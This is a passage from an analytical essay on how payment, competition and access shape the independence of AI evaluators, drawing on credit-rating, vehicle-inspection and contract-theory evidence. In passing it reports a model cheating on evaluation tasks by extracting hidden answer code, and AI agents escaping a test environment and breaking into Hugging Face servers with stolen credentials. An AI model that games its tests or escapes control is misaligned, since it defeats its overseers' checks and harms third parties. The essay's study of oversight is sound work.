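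The older agencies' ratings rose where Fitch's share grew more. A one-standard-deviation increase in Fitch's share, or 14 percentage points, was associated with a one-step upgrade for about one company in five. When Becker and Milbourn compared each company only with itself over time and controlled for its finances, the effect fell to one in nine and the statistical evidence was weaker. For individual bonds, the effect was about one in 17.

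The ratings also became less informative. They explained less of the variation in bond yields, the returns that investors demand for holding the debt, and they predicted defaults less well. In one test, when Fitch's share was small, companies with a low, "speculative" rating were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with a higher, "investment-grade" rating, but only 2.2 times as likely when its share was large.

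Becker and Milbourn checked whether Fitch had grown fastest in industries where defaults were already hard to predict. Company accounts predicted defaults no worse in the industries where Fitch grew fastest, and its growth was unrelated to industry profits or the demand for debt. The results also held when they replaced Fitch's actual market share with one projected from its 1995 position. These checks make a causal effect likely, though market share is a rough measure of competitive pressure.

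Becker and Milbourn think competition most likely caused the decline by reducing the future profits an agency could protect by being accurate, which is a fall in R in the inequality above. Shopping can't explain the decline, because Moody's and S&P rated essentially every public corporate bond in the United States whether or not the issuer paid. AI evaluators face both problems. They are exposed to shopping because they can do little without the developer's cooperation. In this they are closer to agencies that rate complex financial products, whose issuers can avoid a rating by withholding information.

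Rating agencies once sold their ratings to investors. They switched to charging issuers in the early 1970s, around the time cheap photocopying made it easy for investors to share ratings without paying. Moody's switched before S&P did, and *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses this difference in timing to compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average. After S&P also began charging issuers in 1974, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. Higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate, but the timing suggests that who paid influenced the ratings.

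### Vehicle inspections

Ratings involve judgement, so an agency can lean towards its client without breaking any rule. Competition has a similar effect on vehicle emissions tests, even though these have a legal standard. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) covers 28 million tests at 11,423 licensed private facilities in New York State from 2007 to 2010. The state fixed the price at about $27 in the New York City area and $11 elsewhere, so facilities couldn't compete by charging less.

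The fee was small compared with the value of a returning customer. Owners whose cars failed were 11 per cent less likely to return to the same facility the next year. Bennett and colleagues give the example of a 2006 Jeep that needed about $2,200 of service and repairs a year, on which garages typically made a 50 per cent gross margin. Assuming a returning owner brings all of that work, failing the car costs the facility $121 in the following year if the 11 per cent means percentage points, or about $51 if it means 11 per cent of the usual 42 per cent return rate. Both amounts are well above the test fee. A failed car might also need immediate repairs, but its owner could take it elsewhere for those. In 2010, the state revoked 66 inspection licences and suspended 109, which affected roughly 2 per cent of facilities.

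Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by 0.07 percentage points, or slightly more after adjusting for the cars' type, age and mileage. About 7 per cent of cars failed, so with one more competitor, about one in every 100 cars that should have failed passed instead. The first competitor had roughly three times the average effect, and the estimated pass rate kept rising up to the sixth.

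Several comparisons suggest that leniency was the cause. Facilities that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those of a police department or a utility, had no customers to lose, and nearby competitors did not make them more lenient. Competition also had no clear effect on tests of luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch facilities.

Mechanics can hide a fault by erasing the car's stored fault codes, but this also resets some of its internal checks to incomplete. The rules allowed two incomplete checks for cars from model years 1996 to 2000 and only one for newer cars, so the trick was harder to use on newer cars. Competition raised pass rates for the older cars but had almost no effect on the newer ones. Competition therefore seems to corrupt a test mainly where the tester has room to manipulate it. AI evaluators have a great deal of room to do so because they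 have no agreed standard to follow.

New facilities responded to competitors several times as strongly as established ones. The new ones had few regular customers and poor prospects, and 40 per cent of them closed within a year. Many AI evaluation firms are also young, and one that may close within a year has little reputation to protect and badly needs its next contract.

These effects are small compared with the amount of cheating that earlier researchers found. Bennett and colleagues cite estimates from California, Mexico and New York that facilities fraudulently passed between 20 and 50 per cent of cars that should have failed, mostly under an older test that was easier to manipulate. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, found that when a state tightened its emissions standard, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately. Most of the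 cheating probably comes from letting owners choose their inspector at all, rather than from adding one more competitor.

### When competition or reputation improved accuracy

Other evidence is more favourable. Becker and Milbourn cite a study by Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips of agencies that rate insurance companies. When S&P entered this market and ended A.M. Best's monopoly, ratings became more informative, at least according to the researchers' model of what each rating should have been. Becker and Milbourn also cite Covitz and Harrison, who found that concern for reputation outweighed conflicts of interest at Moody's and S&P between 1997 and 2002.

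Hong and Kacperczyk found that competition was beneficial among equity analysts, who forecast companies' earnings and recommend shares. But the investors who use these analysts' work pay for it indirectly, and the forecasts prove right or wrong within months. By contrast, a bond may not mature for 10 or 20 years, and a rare AI disaster may never occur.

In theory, competition can strengthen reputation as well as weaken it. The economist Johannes Hörner showed that a firm has more reason to maintain quality if dissatisfied customers have somewhere else to go. This helps readers of AI evaluations only if they choose the evaluator, since a developer may be dissatisfied with an evaluator for being accurate.

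Who chooses the agency can't be the whole explanation, since a second agency seems to have helped in insurance ratings even though the rated companies were still clients. Perhaps a second agency provides a useful comparison, while a third mainly reduces profits. Becker and Milbourn conclude that reputation seems to work best with modest competition. If so, neither a monopoly evaluator nor a crowded market would be ideal, though no study here establishes the right number of evaluators for AI.

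### Paying private regulators to stay vigilant

A government could try to make competition safer by paying evaluators itself. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a "regulatory market", in which the government sets safety targets and AI companies must hire private regulators to show that they meet them. Bills to license independent verification organisations would create a similar system.

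Each private regulator in the model chooses whether to be high-quality or low-quality. High-quality regulation is more expensive, but it lets the regulator catch an unsafe company 60 per cent of the time, whereas a low-quality regulator never catches one. Companies see this choice before they make their own. A company can always be safe, always be unsafe, or be safe only when its regulator is high-quality. Unsafe companies develop their products faster but risk a disaster, and a regulator that catches them slows them down.

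Bova and colleagues assume that regulators and companies tend to copy more successful peers and occasionally try something new, rather than work out the best strategy. They then calculate how much time the market spends in each pattern of behaviour.

If the government pays every regulator the same amount, a regulator always earns more by doing low-quality work, because it costs less. The government could instead pay a bounty for each unsafe company that a regulator catches. Or it could pay every regulator what Bova and colleagues call a vigilant incentive, and take it back if it discovers that the regulator missed an unsafe company. The table shows a regulator's payoff when the bounty or the vigilant incentive is 1.2 and high quality costs 1 more than low quality.

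| What companies do | Bounty, high quality | Bounty, low quality | Vigilant, high quality | Vigilant, low quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a high-quality regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The last row shows why bounties fail. A good regulator makes companies behave safely, finds nothing and earns no bounty, so it stops investing in quality and the companies become unsafe again. Under the vigilant incentive, the same regulator keeps its payment because there was nothing to miss. This works as long as the payment exceeds the extra cost of high quality.

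The first row shows a weakness of the vigilant incentive. Once companies behave safely whatever the regulator does, low-quality regulators earn more than high-quality ones, and regulators become complacent. In the model, the market therefore occasionally becomes unsafe again, and some regulators remain low-quality.

A larger payment keeps more regulators vigilant, but it can also lead them to slow down companies when the benefits of speed outweigh the risk. Bova and colleagues find that direct government regulation removes more of the danger but causes much more of this overregulation. If losses to people outside the AI companies are counted, and an accident would harm those people enough, overregulation matters little and larger payments become worthwhile.

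Bounties fail here, even though the earlier contracts also paid the evaluator for correct warnings, because companies become safer when they expect a good test. The earlier examples treated danger as a fixed property of the model. Bounties are therefore better suited to flaws that the developer doesn't know about than to risks that it takes deliberately. Bova and colleagues point out that bounties can also tempt regulators to exaggerate.

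The vigilant incentive relies on the government to find the failures that regulators miss, and in the model the government always finds them. If it found only 5 per cent of them, a low-quality regulator would keep its payment 95 per cent of the time, and the payment would have to be more than 20 times the extra cost of high quality. Companies would also have to know how good each regulator was before deciding how safe to be, which is difficult when the regulator's effort is hidden.

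Bova and colleagues use no data from real regulators. They discuss collusion and capture, in which regulators come to serve the companies they oversee, but leave both out of the model. The model also doesn't let a company choose the most lenient regulator or reward a regulator with repeat business. If low-quality regulators attracted extra business worth 0.5, the payment would have to exceed 1.5, so the 1.2 in the table would no longer be enough. The model is a good argument for paying regulators to prevent danger rather than only to find it, but it doesn't show that they would stay independent of their clients.

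### Competition among buyers or among sellers

Competition among evaluators matters more for honest reporting than competition among buyers of a single report. Competing buyers can reduce the evaluator's effort, but an additional buyer can also make honesty more valuable, as the insurer did in the earlier example. When evaluators compete, the developer can switch to another one after a harsh report. If every developer had to use the same evaluator, d would be close to zero and the implicit bonus would disappear, but the evaluator would have less reason to improve its tests.

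Having many sellers does the most harm when the party being evaluated chooses among them. New York's police and utility facilities also had competitors nearby, but their customers couldn't switch. For AI evaluators, how work is assigned therefore deserves at least as much attention as the number of firms. A field trial in Gujarat tested this directly by taking the choice of auditor away from the audited companies.

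Other buyers can also threaten to withdraw future work, and these threats count towards the aggregate contract just as written payments do. But the developer can punish a harsh report the day it arrives, while an insurer can punish a false clearance only later, if it finds out. If the chance of finding out were 5 per cent, an insurer acting alone would need to control more than $12 million of the evaluator's future profit to offset the developer's implicit bonus of $600,000. If independent repeats of the tests exposed 60 per cent of false clearances, it would need to control just over $1 million.

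## The terms on which frontier-model evaluators work

Several of the best-known evaluators take no money from the developers whose models they test, but those developers can still withhold access to the models, internal records and staff that an evaluator needs. Evaluators usually get this access under individually negotiated contracts that the public rarely sees. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of such work. Most of what is known about the terms comes from the evaluators themselves.

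### Who pays, and in what form

METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of AI agents, is unusually open about its income. It lists donations from foundations and individuals, support from the UK AI Security Institute, and a small contract to give technical help to the European AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models under EU law. It has not accepted funding from AI companies, but they give it "significant free tokens", which let it use their models without paying. It has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

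METR therefore has several principals in the economic sense. It advises a regulator while relying on access from companies that the regulator oversees. No single developer could bankrupt it, since METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. But if OpenAI withdrew METR's access, METR could test only OpenAI's public products.

In an earlier fundraising post, METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote that it was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". At the time, METR was willing to accept donations from individual employees of AI companies, but not from senior decision-makers, and only if they made up less than half of its funding. It now refuses all gifts from employees of frontier AI companies. It still accepts free model access, which Barnes listed as another conflict, and uses some of it for research unrelated to any particular evaluation.

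Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, assessed GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI and Gemini 4 Argon for Google DeepMind in autumn 2026. It is unclear whether OpenAI pays for Apollo's current work. OpenAI has said that it offers payment to all its outside assessors, that some decline it, and that payment never depends on the result.

The most detailed public terms are in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from November 2026. Transluce takes no payment for the six-week pilot. OpenAI pays for computing, provides devices and workspace, and must approve the Transluce staff who take part. Transluce can request more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

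Taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. OpenAI named both as testers in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025). The American center announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that gave it access to models before and after release, but it did not publish the texts. The British institute's agreements with developers do not appear to be public either. Both rely largely on developers' voluntary cooperation, and a change in government policy could end their work.

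| Evaluator | Money | Control over access and publication | Developers known to be served |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Donors and governments; free model use from developers | Developers grant access and can require some redactions | Five |
| Apollo Research | Unclear for its current OpenAI work | OpenAI limits access and can request redactions | At least two |
| Transluce | No fee from OpenAI; OpenAI pays for computing | OpenAI decides on access and can request redactions | At least one |
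| UK AI Security Institute | Taxpayers | Terms apparently not public | At least two |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Taxpayers | Terms apparently not public | At least two |

None of these evaluators currently needs a licence to test frontier models. Developers can drop any of them by declining to work with them again.

### What evaluators may publish

METR has asked people not to say that it "audited" GPT-4 or the first Claude models, because it worked under confidentiality agreements and had no right to disclose its findings. By 2026 it was publishing regularly, but developers still had some control over what it published. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR and OpenAI informally agreed that this team would check only for confidential material, and METR says it changed no conclusions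 because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

The test results left METR a lot of room for judgement. METR was estimating the model's time horizon, which is roughly how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of others, based partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it. An evaluator that wanted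 to please its client could have chosen whichever figure suited the client and defended the choice.

Redactions can be harmless. Sato, a member of METR's staff, listed the redactions in METR's 2025 report on GPT-5: details of a checklist, some long extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. Sato said none of them affected the report's conclusions or tone. Readers have to take METR's word for this, though listing the redactions makes its account more credible.

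Anthropic has moved further towards open access. It gave METR an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and METR published its review (METR, 2026). In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would have "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that Anthropic supplies the team's equipment and workspace and can require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

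Anthropic says its evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. That standard is hard to meet in full, because a team that uses Anthropic's offices and computers depends on Anthropic operationally to some extent. Anthropic has engaged the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator. In December 2025, the two companies announced a partnership to bring Claude to Accenture's business clients, which gives Accenture a commercial reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

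OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the resulting pilot much more restrictive, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models.

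*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives Apollo's terms. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot request them merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish information it learns from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. Transluce controls the text of its report but cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

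These terms protect the right to describe restrictions better than the right to publish findings. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to describe restrictions "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the agreement. This right was already useful by 4 December, when EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported Apollo's statement that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. The restrictions might prevent Apollo from determining whether models can act against users, and readers who know this won't mistake an inconclusive report for a reassuring one.

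Goodfire's role is different because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks its work looks much like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. A possible acquisition that large could matter far more to an evaluator's owners than any fee, but would not appear in any evaluation contract.

### FrontierMath

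FrontierMath shows how a secret contract with one principal can damage an evaluator's credibility with others. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group, introduced the benchmark, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in November 2024. OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems, owned them, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch's contract kept it from disclosing this until around 20 December, when OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 per cent of the benchmark. Earlier models had solved about 2 per cent. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's access.

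OpenAI had an ordinary reason to want the solutions, since a company that commissions a test for its own use must be able to score it. But the contributors, rival developers and readers wanted a neutral comparison. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, admitted that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors about the arrangement.

Epoch also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems, and that it was withholding a separate set from OpenAI. Epoch's lead mathematician believed that the o3 score was genuine, but said that Epoch could not vouch for it before running its own test. In April 2025, Epoch tested the released version of o3, which scored about 10 per cent. OpenAI had released a different version from the one it tested in December, and the two tests used different computing budgets and problem sets, so the gap between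 the scores is not evidence of cheating.

Nobody has shown that the funding changed a problem or a score. The harm came from the secrecy, because readers who didn't know about the contract couldn't judge how far to trust the December result.

### The Hugging Face investigation and the OpenAI dismissals

In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to analyse the incident, and they published 91 pages of analysis. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI limited them to the period between 7 and 13 July, when many of the key events took place.

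People who were not party to a contract wanted more information. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry and complained that OpenAI had redacted important details from its own report. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes the outside investigation as "incomplete and limited in scope". METR and Redwood could report truthfully on the week they had studied, but Hawley also wanted to know about other incidents.

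The investigation later became part of an employment dispute. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni in October for a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details.

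The researchers dispute this. Korbak reported being told that the reason for the dismissal was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI models monitorable and, according to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. In the letter, the researchers also said they feared that how OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals would discourage open disagreement about safety.

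The public evidence doesn't show why OpenAI dismissed them. A company can have good reasons to punish a breach of confidentiality even when the information went to an evaluator it hired, and OpenAI may be unable to explain such a breach without revealing more confidential information. But whatever the reason, the dismissals could make other employees more cautious with evaluators. An employee who answers an evaluator's questions must also satisfy two parties: the evaluator, who wants a full answer, and the employer, who pays their salary. A cautious employee may tell the evaluator less, even though the evaluator's own contract hasn't changed.

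The rule that OpenAI must confirm what its employees tell Apollo may reduce this problem by giving employees a safe procedure to follow. It also gives OpenAI a say over which employee statements Apollo can publish.

### Licensing laws and the EU code

So far, the only private check on most of these arrangements is the evaluator's willingness to withdraw. Several American proposals would add licensing. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026. The bill would require the largest frontier developers to hire licensed independent verification organisations, private bodies that would audit their risk management and report to federal overseers. It had not become law by early December. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published that month by the news outlet Transformer, reports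 that a revised version would let the government block dangerous models but sets no binding federal safety standards. Licensed verifiers might therefore still disagree about what a developer must achieve.

Connecticut has passed a law creating a pilot, lasting several years, in which the state's consumer-protection department can approve up to five IVOs. A developer certified by one of them would have an advantage in court but would not be immune from liability. California's SB 813, which failed in 2026, would have shielded certified developers from liability for harm. Virginia has asked a state commission to study the idea.

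A legal advantage gives developers a reason to seek certification, but it can also reduce the incentive for honest testing. In the earlier example with a developer and an insurer, clearing a dangerous model cost them $28 million, more than the $15 million at which honest testing became worthwhile. If the certificate halved what courts made them pay, the loss would fall to $14 million, and they would be slightly better off if the verifier cleared every model untested. Connecticut's limited advantage poses less of this risk than a full shield. Courts could reduce the risk further by ignoring certificates from careless verifiers.

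Licensing gives the state its own penalty, because an IVO that loses its licence loses all its clients at once. The penalty is useful only if the state can detect false clearances. In the earlier repeat-business example, with a 5 per cent chance of discovery, the threat of losing the licence would raise the expected cost of a false clearance from $250,000 to at most $350,000. That is still well below the developer's implicit bonus of $600,000.

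AI Frontiers objects mainly that developers would typically choose and pay the IVOs, and it proposes compulsory insurance instead. The objection applies equally to the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

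Under that chapter, developers of the most capable models must have qualified independent evaluators test those models, in addition to their own tests. A developer is exempt if its model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe. It is also exempt if it searches early and can't find a qualified evaluator, for instance after a public call lasting 20 working days, but it must then take the extra uncertainty into account. To qualify, evaluators must have relevant expertise and good information security, and agree to protect commercial secrets.

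The code also requires developers to give some outside evaluators free access after release, and to send the European AI Office any available external reports, as far as confidentiality allows. This makes the Office better informed than US regulators. But the developer still selects the evaluator for pre-release tests, and can legitimately report that nobody suitable was available.

### Proposed standards and the people proposing them

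*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026 by Miles Brundage and 47 co-authors, proposes four AI Assurance Levels that indicate how far readers can rely on an audit. At level 1, an auditor examines a particular system for a limited time and relies heavily on what the company provides. The paper considers this the best of current practice and a suitable minimum for frontier AI. At level 2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the whole company. The paper recommends this as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, monitoring would be continuous, and the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

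Payment rules don't address the risk that an unbiased auditor who sees only selected documents can be wrong, but a level 1 label would warn readers of that possibility. To limit financial influence, the paper's independence rules would have auditors disclose their financial relationships and use standard contract terms that prevent developers from shopping for a favourable auditor. People moving between developers and auditors, in either direction, would have to wait for a cooling-off period. The paper also calls for urgent research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

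Cooling-off periods matter because a developer can reward an evaluator's staff as well as the evaluator. Barnes wrote that METR needed to recruit excellent researchers to grow, and that this was difficult partly because pay at AI companies was "skyrocketing". A researcher who hopes to work for a developer has a private reason not to offend it, even if METR takes no money from it. OpenAI's rules for its pilot include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

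Many of the paper's authors have an interest in more auditing. They include staff of METR, Apollo, Transluce, the AI Underwriting Company and the testing firm UL Solutions, though the paper says that being listed does not imply agreement with every claim. The two auditors who have criticised the White House accord in print also have an interest in more auditing. They are Desai, of Schellman, and Patrick Sullivan, of the compliance audit firm A-LIGN, who wrote the commentary in Federal News Network. Rules that reserved the accord's work for accredited firms could bring both companies clients and exclude competitors, including research nonprofits.

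Their main criticism is nevertheless easy to check, because the accord is only two pages long and does not define independence. Desai's proposals also go beyond what would help Schellman. Desai wants assessors to disclose commercial relationships and undergo independent quality reviews, and questions the objectivity of any firm that audits controls it helped to design. That last rule could cost a large audit firm some profitable consulting work. *Frontier AI Auditing* also asks for financial disclosure, although many of its authors work for competitors of firms like Schellman. The case for disclosure is therefore stronger than the case for any particular accreditation, in which auditors have the most direct interest.

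### How far the model's assumptions hold

Unlike the earlier examples, which included accuracy payments and penalties, none of the known contracts ties the evaluator's pay to what it finds or to whether its findings prove right. In Bernheim and Whinston's theory, flat pay is efficient when the agent already prefers the action that the principals jointly want. A nonprofit that exists to find dangers, and whose donors share that aim, may fit this case fairly well. A commercial auditor hired under the accord might prefer a quick test, and a flat fee would then give it no reason to do more.

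**Access and renewal.** Evaluators and developers deal with each other repeatedly, whereas the theory assumes a single round. In 2026, METR published six pieces of work on Anthropic's models or practices, and developers decided each time whether to work with it again. METR's record suggests that criticism does not usually end these relationships. In March, a METR employee found several new weaknesses in Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents, and in October Anthropic gave METR deeper access. METR and Redwood staff reported weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring in October, and OpenAI announced a further METR assessment in November.

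This is evidence that developers tolerate some bad news, though it mostly concerns flaws they could fix and would want to know about. It also comes from an evaluator that has kept its access, and an evaluator that had lost access would have less to publish. A finding that delayed a release against the developer's wishes would be a harder test of that tolerance, but none of these engagements appears to have produced one.

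Access also differs from money because it affects what the evaluator can learn. In the earlier example, thorough tests moved the estimated danger from 20 per cent to either 65 or 5. If restricted access let the tests move it only to 35 or 15, they would be worth a ninth as much to the evaluator under the quadratic scoring rule. A developer can therefore make a report much less informative without giving the evaluator any reason to lie. The common-agency model leaves out this power, because its principals can change the agent's pay but not the actions available to it.

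**Shared outcomes.** The common-agency model assumes that all principals see the same outcome. In practice, OpenAI and its board committee will see all of Transluce's findings, while everyone else will see a redacted report on released models only. METR also restricts information internally. It limits knowledge of unreleased models, including which developer owns them, to the researchers directly involved, and tells staff not to comment on AI companies on the basis of non-public information (METR 2026). These rules protect secrets that developers would otherwise refuse to share. But a donor or an insurer can't reward or punish the evaluator for a finding it never sees, so Bernheim and Whinston's proof that every principal wants the same total contract does not apply.

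METR accepts developers' access but refuses their money. The standard common-agency model does not allow this, because the agent must take everything offered or nothing. Refusing the money removes the most obvious financial incentive, but METR still needs the access to do the evaluation.

The insurer in the earlier examples is still mostly hypothetical, and no insurer is among the known funders or clients of METR, Apollo or Transluce. The closest arrangement Desai mentions is a joint offering from the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, and the AI Underwriting Company. It combines a standard review of a company's security controls with a certification for AI agents that includes new technical tests every quarter. The offering is designed for businesses that sell or use agents, not for assessing whether a frontier model could cause a catastrophe.

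Without an insurer, the developer in the example preferred every model to be cleared without testing. Evaluators such as METR still publish unwelcome findings, probably because their donors and staff care about people outside the contracts. The donors partly fill the insurer's role, but they bear no loss when a report is wrong and have no claims records to reveal an evaluator's mistakes.

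## Changing who pays the evaluator and who writes the contract

METR can refuse developers' money because donors support it. Commercial auditors have no donors, so most plans to make them independent put somebody between the developer and the evaluator. Bernheim and Whinston described two ways to do this in 1986. In one, an outside party pays the principals but never the agent. In the other, an intermediary collects the principals' offers and is the only party that contracts with the agent.

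### The two remedies of 1986

Separate contracts fall short because each principal ignores what the others gain from better work. An outside party can correct this by giving each principal the others' stakes as well as its own. It pays principal i

βᵢ + (q − qᵢ) − [(J − 1)/J]y*

where y* is the best joint contract and βᵢ is a fixed fee. The part q − qᵢ is what the outcome is worth to the other principals. The last part cancels principal i's reason to capture what the others pay the agent. If each principal then offers the agent an equal share of y*, none of them gains by changing its offer.

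In the earlier linear model, each unit of the evaluator's effort was worth 0.8 to an insurer and 0.2 to a developer. Effort was 0.67 under a joint contract and 0.50 under separate contracts. For each unit of the result, an outside party could pay the developer 0.47 and collect 0.13 from the insurer. Both would then have a stake of 0.67, each would offer the evaluator 0.33, and effort would return to 0.67, the level under the joint contract.

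This works only if the outside party cannot make its own deal with the evaluator. The outside party pays out a net 0.33 for each unit of the result, so it would prefer worse results. If it could write its own contract, it would charge the evaluator 0.53 per unit. Effort would then fall to 0.40, the same as with any third principal and lower than if nobody had tried to help.

One of the original principals can take the outside party's role if it gives up its contract with the agent. The insurer, for example, could stop paying the evaluator and instead vary the developer's premium by 0.8 for each unit of the result. The developer would then bear all the consequences of the evaluator's work, and the developer's contract alone would produce an effort of 0.67.

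With an intermediary, the principals make their offers to it, and it decides what to offer the agent. If the intermediary is risk-neutral and can pay penalties, the principals get the benefit of contracting with a risk-neutral agent, even though the person doing the work is risk-averse. In the linear model, the developer and the insurer together offer the intermediary 1 per unit of the result. It passes on 0.67 to the evaluator and bears the rest of the risk.

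An intermediary can also help when the evaluator has no money to pay penalties. In the earlier example with a developer and two insurers, the parties stood to lose $28 million if a dangerous model was released, and the only possible outcome was that the evaluator cleared every model without testing it. An intermediary would restore honest testing and raise the principals' combined payoff from $4.4 million to $6 million. It might receive $2 million for each correct report, pay a little over $8 million when a cleared model proved dangerous, and pay a little over $500,000 when the evaluator flagged a safe one. The intermediary therefore needs much more money than the evaluator has.

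The principals must also be unable to pay the evaluator directly. Suppose the intermediary takes over the insurer's whole stake in the linear model, but the developer can still contract with the evaluator. There are two principals again, and effort falls back to 0.50. By Lemma 1, payments that principals make to one another beforehand change nothing if they can all still deal with the agent, because each can undo the others' offers.

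For AI, a ban on direct payments would have to cover more than fees, because a developer that pays through an intermediary can still offer the evaluator consultancy work or hire the evaluator's staff. The developer also controls access to the model, which an intermediary cannot supply without the developer's help.

Even if both remedies work perfectly, they achieve only what the principals would have chosen together. Suppose the developer and the insurer would lose only $12 million if a dangerous model were released. Blanket clearance is then worth $7.6 million to them and honest testing at most $7 million, so an intermediary acting in their interest would buy blanket clearance. The $95 million of harm to outsiders in the earlier example would not affect the intermediary's choice.

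### Asking the principals what good work is worth

An outside party can't set the right payments unless it knows the principals' stakes, which the principals may have reason to misstate. An insurer might understate the value of thorough tests, hoping the developer will pay for them. *Incomplete Information VCG Contracts for Common Agency* (Alon, Lavi and colleagues, 2021) adapts a solution from auction theory. VCG stands for Vickrey, Clarke and Groves, three economists who designed payment rules under which bidders do best by truthfully stating what something is worth to them.

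Each principal reports its value for every possible outcome. The contract gets the agent to choose the action with the highest total value minus cost, and charges each principal according to how its report affects everyone else. In the first worked example of this theory, thorough testing cost $300,000 and a quick test $200,000. Without the insurer, the developer and the evaluator would do best with the quick test, which is worth $370,000 to them after its cost. The insurer's report changes the choice to thorough testing, which is worth $294,000 to them, so the insurer pays the $76,000 difference on average. The developer's report doesn't change the choice, so the developer pays nothing.

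The insurer has no reason to lie, because its report affects the price only by changing which test is run. But $76,000 doesn't cover a $300,000 evaluation. The evaluator would have to absorb the missing $224,000, or somebody outside the arrangement would have to contribute it. If the principals' values could be as low as zero, charging them more would leave some truthful principals worse off than if they had stayed out.

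Alon and colleagues prove that this conflict is general. Every contract that makes honesty each principal's best choice and gets the agent to choose the most valuable action belongs to the VCG family. In some settings, no contract in that family both protects the agent from having to pay and leaves every principal willing to take part. This can happen even with a single principal. In the earlier example, honest testing cost $1 million, but an evaluator that could not pay penalties had to be paid $2 million on average to do it. A VCG contract could charge a lone principal only the $1 million cost.

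Where a contract with all these properties exists, their algorithm finds it in a reasonable time. The gain can be large, because if n principals simply offer to pay what they say an outcome is worth to them, the result can be as low as roughly 1/n of the best possible total. But the method assumes that everyone knows which actions the agent can take, what they cost and how likely each outcome is, and nobody has this information for a search for unknown dangers in a new AI model.

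*BROCADE* (Shi, Lavi and Zhang, October 2026) extends the approach to several agents, such as evaluation firms working on different parts of one assessment. A broker with no interests of its own takes bids from the principals and announces what each will pay and each agent will receive if the project succeeds. The broker mainly simplifies the design, because ten principals and five agents then need 15 payments instead of 50. Shi and colleagues prove that direct contracts could achieve anything that a broker who pays out exactly what it collects can achieve.

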